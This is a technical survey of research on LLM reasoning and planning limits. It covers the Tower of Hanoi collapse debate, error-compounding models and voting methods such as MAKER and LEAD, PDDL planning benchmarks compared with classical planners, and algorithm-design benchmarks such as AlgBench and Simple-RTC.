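Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one is no evidence of understanding. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps. Both sides have a point. A model that writes even a memorised program can state the right procedure, so the collapse on Hanoi cannot be due to lacking one. But the models still could not follow the procedure for 255 moves. Tong, Feng and colleagues measured this gap between writing programs and executing them.

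In another Apple experiment, Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode for the solution to the prompt, and the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. They found this surprising, since following a method should be easier than finding one. But if the models had already learned the method for Hanoi, the pseudocode added no new information. The result was the same on the less familiar Checker Jumping, but the pseudocode there was a general search that tries moves and backs up when stuck, so the model still had to find the solution.

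### A few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether asking for shorter answers would prevent the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of Hanoi moves, then sent a new prompt that started from the resulting position. In ten trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks, the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. It also used fewer tokens per request on the puzzles it couldn't solve, although no request called for a long answer. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at 4 disks, mostly making legal moves but going back and forth without finishing.

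Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies partly in the puzzle itself. Their experiment is good evidence against output limits as the cause of the failure, but compounding errors could still be a cause. Nobody corrected wrong moves between prompts, so the model still had to complete the entire solution without a serious mistake.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025), Su, Marques and colleagues removed much of that burden by letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 move one disk at a time in a simulated puzzle. The simulator blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one, so the models did not have to keep track of the disks. They could also undo a bad move.

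The models' performance collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They kept returning to earlier positions, and with 8 disks, about 40% of the time they repeated a continuation they had already tried. As the puzzle grew, their choices moved further from both the best choices and random ones, so they were following some pattern that did not lead to the goal.

This is the best evidence among the follow-ups that models do something wrong besides losing track of the puzzle's state. But Su and colleagues ran each setting only once, apparently without the models' reasoning modes. They also gave the models no strategy and kept the full history of moves in the prompt, which may have encouraged the repetition.

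### How accurate each move has to be

By the rule for compounding errors, a model has an even chance of finishing 255 moves if its accuracy per move is

$$0.5^{1/255} \approx 0.9973$$

or 99.73%. The requirement rises quickly with the number of disks:

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy per move for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 99.73% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 99.93% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 99.998% |
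| 20 | 1,048,575 | 99.99993% |

Sinha and colleagues apply this reasoning to the Apple results. They argue that the models must know the plan, because they follow it correctly for many moves before failing, and that they go wrong in carrying it out. Their own test gives models the plan and asks them to keep a running total. Within a single answer, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it answered directly, while DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and GPT-5 managed far more.

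A constant error rate is too simple, however, as the near-perfect scores on 5 disks suggest. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in attention add up over the length of a task and cause a wrong token only when their total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the error can plausibly go. For q = 2 it reduces to

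$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

where a is the share of fully correct answers and c the length of the task. The table compares this formula with a constant error rate, taking the number of moves as the length and setting both to 50% at 8 disks:

| Disks | Constant error rate | Accumulating errors, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84% | 100% |
| 7 | 71% | 94% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 25% | 16% |
| 10 | 6% | 4% |

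Accumulating errors thus produce almost perfect scores followed by a steep drop, without any change in how the model works. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks. It fitted most results closely, but deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. The close fit means that a sudden collapse needs no special explanation, though it does not confirm that accumulating errors are the cause.

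### A million moves without an error

If small errors are the problem, correcting them at every move should solve it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built on that principle. Using GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

In each call, the model must give one move and the resulting position. The prompt contains only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. This is enough for a well-known Hanoi strategy, which alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that does not involve that disk.

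MAKER asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model had often become confused in those. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

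Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates of around one in a thousand for answers of normal length. At that rate, one call per move would produce about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. With k = 3, the value they used, the error rate per move drops to about one in a billion, and the chance of finishing without an error is about 99.9%.

The calculation assumes that errors on repeated attempts are independent, and for this puzzle they were nearly so. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. A few moves were harder, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

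The error rate per move also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, but when models wrote whole solutions in one answer, they seem to have made more errors per move on larger puzzles. This suggests that the difficulty comes much more from the length of the answer than from the size of the puzzle. However, GPT-4.1-mini provided only reliable single moves, which is much less than solving the puzzle alone. People supplied the strategy and divided up the task, and an ordinary program tracked the position and counted the votes.

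### Mistakes that voting cannot fix

Voting fails when a model gives the same wrong answer most of the time. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), who also work at Apple, found that this happens on some moves in Checker Jumping. They gave the model a strategy for choosing each move and banned tools, as in the Apple study. On Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move. On Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it got some moves wrong more than half the time.

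The models usually failed because they wrote the new board incorrectly after choosing the right move. In a long row of identical red checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent these errors, but they did not test this.

Their method, LEAD, first asks for a single move several times. If the answers differ, it asks for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before, and takes a vote on the move in question. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, by the number of checkers of each colour:

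| Method | o4-mini, 11 | o4-mini, 12 | o4-mini, 13 | GPT-5.2, 15 | GPT-5.2, 16 | GPT-5.2, 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| One call per move, with voting | 76 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| LEAD | 100 | 56 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of puzzles with 16 checkers of each colour and none with 15, so puzzle size alone cannot explain its failures. The difficult moves also differed from model to model. However, LEAD uses many more tokens than plain voting. For the 195 moves of the 13-checker puzzle, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens with LEAD and 1.5 million with plain voting.

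### Whether a sharp drop is evidence of failed reasoning

Some researchers still interpret the collapse as the Apple team did. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once the puzzles passed a certain size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They argue that a model that truly reasons should get worse gradually, so a sudden drop suggests pattern matching.

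That inference is weak. Even a constant error rate makes success on Hanoi fall steeply, as Utsho and colleagues note. They also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, but even a gradual decline has such a point.

The later evidence favours execution errors as the main cause of the collapse on Hanoi. The models could write a correct program for the puzzle, and even a small model chose nearly every move correctly when it had the strategy and the current position. Output limits matter only for much larger puzzles. The Apple team's measurements still hold, and they show that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure without outside help, even when they could state it. But execution errors do not explain why models write less as a puzzle gets harder. The drop in tokens even on Gemini's short requests suggests that models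 sometimes give up.

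## Planning benchmarks

Planning benchmarks test whether a model can find a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. They cover many kinds of problem, unlike the Tower of Hanoi, which can be solved at any size with one well-known rule. Their results seem hard to reconcile. In one study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the winners of a planning competition. In others, LLMs could not reliably list the legal moves in a situation or push a single box down a corridor.

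### A planning problem in PDDL

Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The most common test domain is Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle from the Apple study, here with a hand that can hold one block. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, give an example with four coloured blocks. In PDDL, it looks roughly like this:

```
(:objects red blue orange yellow)
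(:init (on red blue) (on yellow orange)
       (on-table blue) (on-table orange)
       (clear red) (clear yellow) (hand-empty))
(:goal (on orange red))
```

A block is clear if nothing is on top of it, and any fact missing from the initial state is false. There are four actions: pick-up takes a block from the table, put-down returns it there, unstack lifts a block off another, and stack places it on one. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before it, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. For unstack, these are:

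```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

If s is the set of facts that are true now, an action a leads to the new state

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

where del(a) contains the facts it makes false and add(a) those it makes true. Four actions solve the example:

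| Action | Preconditions | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| unstack yellow orange | yellow is on orange and clear; hand is empty | hand holds yellow; orange is clear |
| put-down yellow | hand holds yellow | yellow is on the table; hand is empty |
| pick-up orange | orange is on the table and clear; hand is empty | hand holds orange |
| stack orange red | hand holds orange; red is clear | orange is on red; hand is empty |

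A plan is *valid* if every action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds at the end. A validator, most often a program called VAL, checks this by simulating the plan. It would reject a plan that began by picking up the orange block, because the yellow block is on top of it. GPT-4's plan for this problem was valid, but it also moved the red block to the table, so it took six actions instead of four. *Satisficing* planning accepts any valid plan, while *optimal* planning accepts only a shortest one.

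### Planners as the yardstick

With PDDL, researchers can generate new problems of almost any size and check the answers automatically. Validation also catches errors that a simple success rate misses. For example, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) points out that a system may reach its goal after an illegal action.

PDDL also allows a comparison with *classical planners*, ordinary programs that can read a problem from any domain written in the language. A planner searches through the states that the actions can produce. It chooses which state to explore next using a *heuristic*, an estimate of how many steps remain. One well-known heuristic assumes that actions never make a fact false. In the example, it counts three actions: clearing the orange block, picking it up and stacking it. The true minimum is four, because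 the hand must put the yellow block down first. Even so, in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found that this estimate ranked problems from three domains in nearly the same order as the lengths of their shortest plans, with an average rank correlation of 0.93.

A planner does not use the meanings of names, so its performance stays the same when a researcher replaces every name with a random string. An LLM may do much worse after the same change.

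### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

PlanBench contains about 26,000 prompts based on Blocksworld and on Logistics, a domain in which trucks and planes deliver packages. Its main Blocksworld test has 600 problems. Each prompt describes the rules in English and gives one solved example. A version of GPT-3 solved 6.8% of the problems, and GPT-4 solved 34.3%. On the simpler task of describing the state that results from a sequence of legal actions, GPT-4 was correct only 31.8% of the time.

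To test how much the models relied on everyday knowledge about blocks, Valmeekam and colleagues also made versions that replaced the usual names with misleading words or random strings. The version with misleading words is called Mystery Blocksworld.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, retested the benchmark in September 2024. Among models without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B scored highest on ordinary Blocksworld, at 62.6%, but none of these models reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. Even when the prompt explained how to translate Mystery Blocksworld's strange words back, GPT-4 scored only 10%.

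OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did far better, solving 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of those with random strings. But these problems all have only three to five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The model solved 23.6% of 110 larger ordinary problems, which have 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps.

The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in each version, taking about a quarter of a second on average. o1-preview took 40 seconds on ordinary problems and 111 seconds on those with random strings, and cost about $42 per hundred problems. Other reasoning models reached a similar level over the next year. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) reports that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning each had an average success rate of 63.4% across several PDDL domains.

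### Gemini 3.1 Pro against competition winners

By then, PlanBench's problems were too small to measure the best models' progress. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduced a much harder test based on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The test has 45 newly generated tasks per domain, 360 in all, with the same range of sizes as the competition's tasks. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some need plans of more than 1,000 steps. A 2026 revision of the study includes Gemini 3.1 Pro.

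Each model received the PDDL files for its task, solved examples from two other domains, and a short checklist that reminded it, for instance, to use only the domain's own actions. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks each system solved:

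| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restack blocks) | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (paint a pattern on a floor) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
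| Rovers (collect data on a planet) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (push boxes to marked cells) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total of 360 | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 89 tasks to the planner's 53. On the other six domains, the planner solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. Corrêa and colleagues observe that LLMs do especially well where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. In Spanner, for example, each spanner works only once, so the agent can simply pick up every spanner it passes. Under a heuristic that ignores how actions make facts false, one spanner is enough for all the nuts, which probably explains LAMA's low score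 there.

Gemini often used a simple method in Blocksworld too, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. This takes at most four actions per block and works for any number of blocks, although the plan may be longer than necessary. A model can therefore do well on the test by finding a general procedure and carrying it out accurately over many steps. The longest valid plan in the study, by GPT-5 for a Miconic task, had 1,729 steps. By the rule for compounding errors, a model needs about 99.96% accuracy per step to have an even chance of completing a plan that long. Failures in early 2025 on puzzles of a few hundred moves are therefore a poor guide to what later models can do.

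The overall lead of 11 tasks is small. Each model had only one attempt per task, and Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, so chance alone can move a score by several tasks. The three planners also have different strengths. Using the best of them for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini. It is still a remarkable result for a general-purpose model, since GPT-3.5 had solved none of these tasks:

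| Model | Standard names | Random names | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The planners run on a single processor core and typically solve a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues say the LLMs use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. The comparison covers only satisficing planning, in which any valid plan is acceptable. Corrêa and colleagues expect classical planners to keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible.

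### What disguised names change

Gemini 3.1 Pro often named the original domain in its reasoning traces, even though every word in the problem was a random string. It recognised Sokoban, for example, from the grid and the way one object pushes another. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

Remembering similar problems from training may have helped the model on the domains it recognised. But if recognition explained its success, obfuscation should have hurt it more on the four domains it did not recognise. Instead, the number of tasks it solved fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 on the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 on the others. This supports Corrêa and colleagues' conclusion that recalling the domain cannot account for most of the model's performance. However, the model used many more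 reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

Debnath and colleagues measured the effect of names by renaming an increasing share of Blocksworld's predicates (the words for facts, such as "clear") without changing which actions were possible. The LLM they tested produced valid plans for 67.5% of problems with the original names and 40.0% with every predicate renamed. It never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed and impossible actions. Its answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, so if a reasoning model had more tokens to work out the new names, its accuracy might fall less.

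Some names confuse models more than random strings do. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes a way to search for names that mislead a model as much as possible. These names sharply reduced performance on Blocksworld and also worked against other reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b. Yet models could mostly translate the disguised domains back into everyday terms, and in one test this raised o4-mini's success rate from 60% to 98%. The misleading names were evidently a bigger obstacle for o4-mini than the planning. GPT-4, by contrast, gained little from a ready-made translation.

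### Questions about actions and states

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests eight smaller skills that planners use, rather than the ability to write whole plans. It has 1,040 questions from 13 domains. In the four-block example above, one task might be to list every action that is possible at the start. The correct answer is unstacking red from blue or yellow from orange, and a model that names only one of them gets no credit. Another task is to name a *landmark*, a fact that must become true at some point in every plan, such as the hand holding the orange block.

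| The model has to give | GPT-4o | o1-preview | GPT OSS 120B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action possible now | 25% | 44% | 0% | 5% |
| Everything an action makes true or false | 78% | 89% | 79% | 77% |
| A fact that can never become true | 32% | 66% | 68% | 24% |
| An action that can never become possible | 1% | 12% | 13% | 1% |
| The first impossible action in a plan | 62% | 26% | 70% | 53% |
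| A plan with needless actions removed | 54% | 46% | 5% | 52% |
| A landmark | 29% | 56% | 49% | 20% |
| An action that brings the goal closer | 55% | 80% | 78% | 36% |

Most scores are below 65%, but Kokel and colleagues go too far in concluding that the models lack even the most basic skill, recognising which actions are possible. GPT OSS 120B scored zero on listing the possible actions but chose a good next action 78% of the time, and a good next action has to be possible. All-or-nothing scoring explains part of the difference. With partial credit, o1-preview's score would rise from 44% to 57%. When o1-preview had to find the first impossible action, 86% of its wrong answers were off by one position.

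Kokel and colleagues limited most models to 1,000 tokens of output, and the two GPT OSS models to 4,000. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, on six of the eight question types. Reasoning models often need thousands of tokens, so the limit probably cut some of R1's answers short.

More capable models don't improve equally on all the questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the benchmark to newer open models, including Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. They fitted a statistical model in which two separate abilities determine the probability that model i answers question j correctly:

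$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \times \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2})$$

Here θ measures the model's two abilities, b measures how much of each the question demands, and σ turns the difference between each ability and the demand for it into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. This formula fitted the answers better than one with a single ability.

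The ability that mattered most for questions about possible actions and their immediate effects improved with larger models and with written reasoning, but the ability that mattered most for landmarks and for facts or actions that can never occur hardly improved. Keeping lists of visited states and dead ends in files did not generally help either. The largest models tested had only 27 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether this weakness persists in the strongest models.

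Questions about what can never happen are harder in principle, because a model has to rule out every sequence of actions rather than find one that works. Earlier models also had trouble recognising when no plan exists. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with no solution, it recognised only 27 as unsolvable and wrote out a full plan for 54.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found the same weakness in four older models, which recognised fewer than 10% of unsolvable problems. They described 50 tasks from five domains in English, including ten unsolvable tasks, and used a hidden PDDL version of each task to determine which actions were legal. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan at once. When the models acted step by step, and one illegal action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. Acting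 step by step should not have been harder, since a model could have planned everything before its first action. But the models rarely checked the current state before acting, and illegal actions caused most of the failures. Corrêa and colleagues count only valid plans, so their results do not show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro can recognise an impossible goal.

### One box in a corridor

Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with one player, one box and one goal. In text, a short corridor looks like this:

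```
#@   $   .#
```

The player (@) must walk to the box ($) and push it onto the goal (.). The solution is to move right seven times. Six moves leave the box short of the goal, and an eighth would push it into the wall (#). The test has corridors of 20 lengths, from 5 to 100, each in four orientations. Monti and colleagues gave each of the resulting puzzles to GPT-5-mini, GPT-oss 120B and DeepSeek-R1 eight times, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and accepted only the exact shortest solution.

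Accuracy fell sharply on solutions longer than about 25 to 30 moves. Monti and colleagues suggest that this reflects a basic limit on planning ahead, but their detailed results suggest that the models had trouble counting moves. A corridor offers no choice of route, and when the models answered wrongly, they usually chose the right direction but gave the wrong number of moves. On long corridors, they also often repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

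An experiment with a classical planner supports this explanation. GPT-5-mini had to write the map as a PDDL problem, which the planner then solved, but this improved the results only modestly. There were only seven syntax errors in 320 runs. Most of the other failures came from well-formed PDDL files that described the map incorrectly, often with the wrong number of cells. Since the planner did all the planning, these errors must have come from reading the map. Vertical corridors were especially difficult, perhaps because each cell is on a new line and the model has to count line breaks.

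### Why the results conflict

Much of the difference in results comes from which models each study tested. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the 360 planning tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, and neither ACPBench Hard nor SokoBench reports a score for a model as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the tests themselves must also matter, because all three studies included DeepSeek-R1 and its results varied. It solved 157 of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks, including 10 of the 45 in Sokoban, yet it listed all the possible actions in only 5% of cases in ACPBench Hard and failed on long corridors in SokoBench.

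| | Corrêa and colleagues | ACPBench Hard | SokoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 | o1-preview, GPT OSS 120B | GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-oss 120B |
| Problem given as | PDDL | English | A map drawn in characters |
| Correct answer | Any valid plan | Depends on the question; often a complete list or something impossible | The exact shortest solution |
| Output limit | The provider's default | 1,000 tokens; 4,000 for GPT OSS | 32,768 tokens |

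The form of the input matters most for SokoBench. PDDL names every cell and specifies which cells are adjacent, so a model can move from one cell to the next by following these links. On a drawn map, the model has to count the cells in a row of identical characters.

On ACPBench Hard, the token limit and the kind of question probably matter more than the input format. Adding the PDDL files to the English description raised DeepSeek-V3's average only from 39% to 47%. The kind of question matters because a model can write a valid plan without listing all the possible actions or naming something that can never happen.

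### Newer models as authors of planners

In studies from autumn 2026, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote programs for planning instead of individual plans. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), it wrote a program for each of 13 domains, meant to solve every problem in that domain. It also wrote proofs and had to revise them until they passed in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It succeeded on all 13 domains, and for 10 of them its first program solved all six trial problems.

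*LeanPlan* (2026) applies a similar approach to optimal planning. GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic for each domain and proves in Lean that it never overestimates the number of steps left. A suitable search using such a heuristic is guaranteed to find a shortest plan. LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 221. LeanPlan also solved 67 of 270 tasks from three new domains, compared with Scorpion's 51. These domains were unpublished before the experiments, so GPT-5.6 Sol could not have seen them in training.

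LeanPlan has an advantage over Scorpion because it gets a heuristic written for each domain, while Scorpion has to work on any domain. An ordinary search program finds LeanPlan's plans, so the result shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can write useful and provably correct parts of a planner, but not that it can find shortest plans itself. Even so, classical planners no longer outperform planners that use LLM-written heuristics in optimal planning.

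## Tests of choosing, adapting and programming an algorithm

To write a planner, a model has to find a method rather than just follow one. Other tests examine parts of this skill, such as adapting a textbook algorithm, recognising which problems an algorithm solves and designing a new one. On some of these tests, LLMs did worse than random guessing. But in autumn 2026 an OpenAI model found algorithms faster than mathematicians had believed possible.

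### Adapting an algorithm that the prompt names

Contest problems often need several algorithms, so a wrong answer does not show which of them a model has failed to master. *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses more than 3,000 new problems, written by experienced programming competitors, that each need exactly one of 27 algorithms. The prompt names the algorithm and forbids running code. The model has to adapt the algorithm to the problem and work through it in words, within 32,000 tokens.

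The 27 algorithms fall into six groups. The global group consists mostly of *dynamic programming*, which solves smaller versions of a problem first and stores the results in a table. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Group | Examples | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-optimised | Recursion, breadth-first search | 92 | 89 | 77 | 90 |
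| Arrays | Binary search, running totals | 88 | 83 | 80 | 75 |
| Graph structure | Network flow, matching | 70 | 70 | 78 | 69 |
| Local optimisation | Greedy methods, Dijkstra | 69 | 63 | 71 | 68 |
| Global optimisation | Dynamic programming, Floyd-Warshall | 49 | 43 | 48 | 45 |
| Heuristic search | A* | 49 | 30 | 39 | 39 |

These are pass@k scores, which count a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is right. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the score is

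$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Sun and colleagues do not state k. If it were 5, a score of 49% would correspond to only about 13% for a single answer. They also rescale the scores to compare the models, but the rescaled scores are useful only for ranking.

One result suggests that some problems are faulty. On dynamic programming over trees, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 30%, while the nine leading models scored between 12% and 22%. The small model is unlikely to be better at this kind of problem. Unclear wording or wrong reference answers could explain its higher score.

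One published example shows how easily a problem can be misworded. The task is to count the ways eight students of different heights can stand in three rows, with six in front and one in each row behind. Heights must fall from left to right and from back to front. If the rows line up on the left, only one arrangement is possible, so the problem needs no dynamic programming. With the row of six at the back, there would be 21 arrangements.

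### Why dynamic programming scores are low

Sun and colleagues blame the way developers train reasoning models. They argue that reinforcement learning on a mixture of problems rewards right answers but does not teach a model why a solution takes the form it does. They recommend organising training around algorithms instead.

They trained no models, so their data do not test this claim. A proper test would be to train two copies of one model on equal amounts of data, one on mixed problems and the other on one algorithm at a time, and compare their scores.

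The length of the calculation probably explains part of the weakness. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale solved 78% of the problems on shortest routes from one node, but only 38% of those on shortest routes between all pairs of nodes. Floyd-Warshall, the usual method for all pairs, has a one-line rule, so designing the method is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But even a graph of ten nodes needs 1,000 updates.

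Sun and colleagues also see a limit in how little larger models help with global optimisation, though the score still rose from 25% with Qwen3-4B to 39% with Qwen3-235B. The gain was smaller than on graph structure, where the score rose from 26% to 60%, but larger than on arrays.

To examine the wrong answers, the researchers used one LLM to divide each answer into sections and another to label the errors. In dynamic programming, models often set up a suitable table, then broke off with a word such as "wait" and looked for a better method instead of filling the table in. The researchers call this *strategic over-shift*.

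To explain this, Sun and colleagues measured the *entropy* of each token:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

Here p(v) is the probability the model gives to token v. Entropy is close to zero when the model is almost certain what comes next, as it often is for the digits and brackets in a table. They found many low-entropy tokens within ten tokens of words like "wait" and "but". They suggest that reinforcement learning discourages predictable text and so pushes models to abandon long, routine calculations.

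This is possible, but the evidence is weak. Answers that use tables are full of digits and brackets, so many of these characters would also appear near words chosen at random. The label for over-exploration mentions only dynamic programming, which partly explains why it is common there. In the published example, the abandoned rule contains two variables, m and n, that the model never defined, so it was sensible for the model to stop and reconsider.

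### Designing first, then coding

AlgBench forbids code, so it tests execution as well as adaptation. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning*, argue that older graph tests underrate models because those tests also require execution. They think models fail because they try to imitate graph algorithms by hand when they should be designing them.

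Their alternative, Simple-RTC (short for "reasoning then coding"), divides the work into four steps:

1. The LLM restates the problem without its data and fixes a format for input and output.
2. It writes a program to extract the graph from the original text.
3. It designs an algorithm in pseudocode without seeing the graph.
4. It turns the pseudocode into a Python program, which a computer runs.

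Hu and colleagues compared this with GPT-4o-mini reasoning in words and with GraphTeam, an earlier system that looks up functions in a graph library and writes code to call them. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | GPT-4o-mini in words | GraphTeam | Simple-RTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLGraph | 41.4 | 97.8 | 99.3 |
| GraphQA | 61.3 | 94.5 | 99.9 |
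| GraphInstruct | 59.9 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| GraphWiz test set | 51.6 | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| GraphArena | 35.1 | 44.3 | 97.5 |
| GraphAlgorithm | 14.3 | 8.7 | 33.7 |

On the first four tests, GraphTeam achieves most of the gain by calling ready-made functions. Running code can therefore explain most of the improvement, and a code interpreter similarly helped GPT-4 on CLRS-30. Asking the model to design an algorithm adds little when a library already contains one.

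Design matters much more on GraphArena. For the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, GraphTeam solved nothing. Simple-RTC solved every small problem and 95.2% of the large ones, which have up to 20 cities. Its program used dynamic programming to store the best route for each set of visited cities and each final city. With 20 cities, that takes roughly

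$$20^2 \times 2^{20} \approx 4 \times 10^8$$

steps, while checking every round trip would mean comparing about 6 × 10¹⁶ of them.

Hu and colleagues built GraphAlgorithm to make library functions less useful. It has 239 problems from four programming-contest sites and 3,041 test instances, with graphs of around 1,000 nodes. GraphTeam, which can run code, did worse on it than GPT-4o-mini reasoning in words, so being able to run code was not enough. Simple-RTC's score rose significantly when a stronger reasoning model did the design step and GPT-4o-mini still wrote the code, which is good evidence that weak design had been limiting the score.

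Their argument is therefore right about problem-solving, since GPT-4o-mini could solve far more graph problems than it solved in its written answers. But the older tests still fairly measured how well it could execute an algorithm in words. The comparison also changes more than the focus of the reasoning, because Simple-RTC keeps the graph out of the prompt during design, which Wang and colleagues found helps on its own. Stronger models may also have remembered published contest solutions. *AlgoBench* (2026) reduces this risk by generating variants that the original solution no longer solves.

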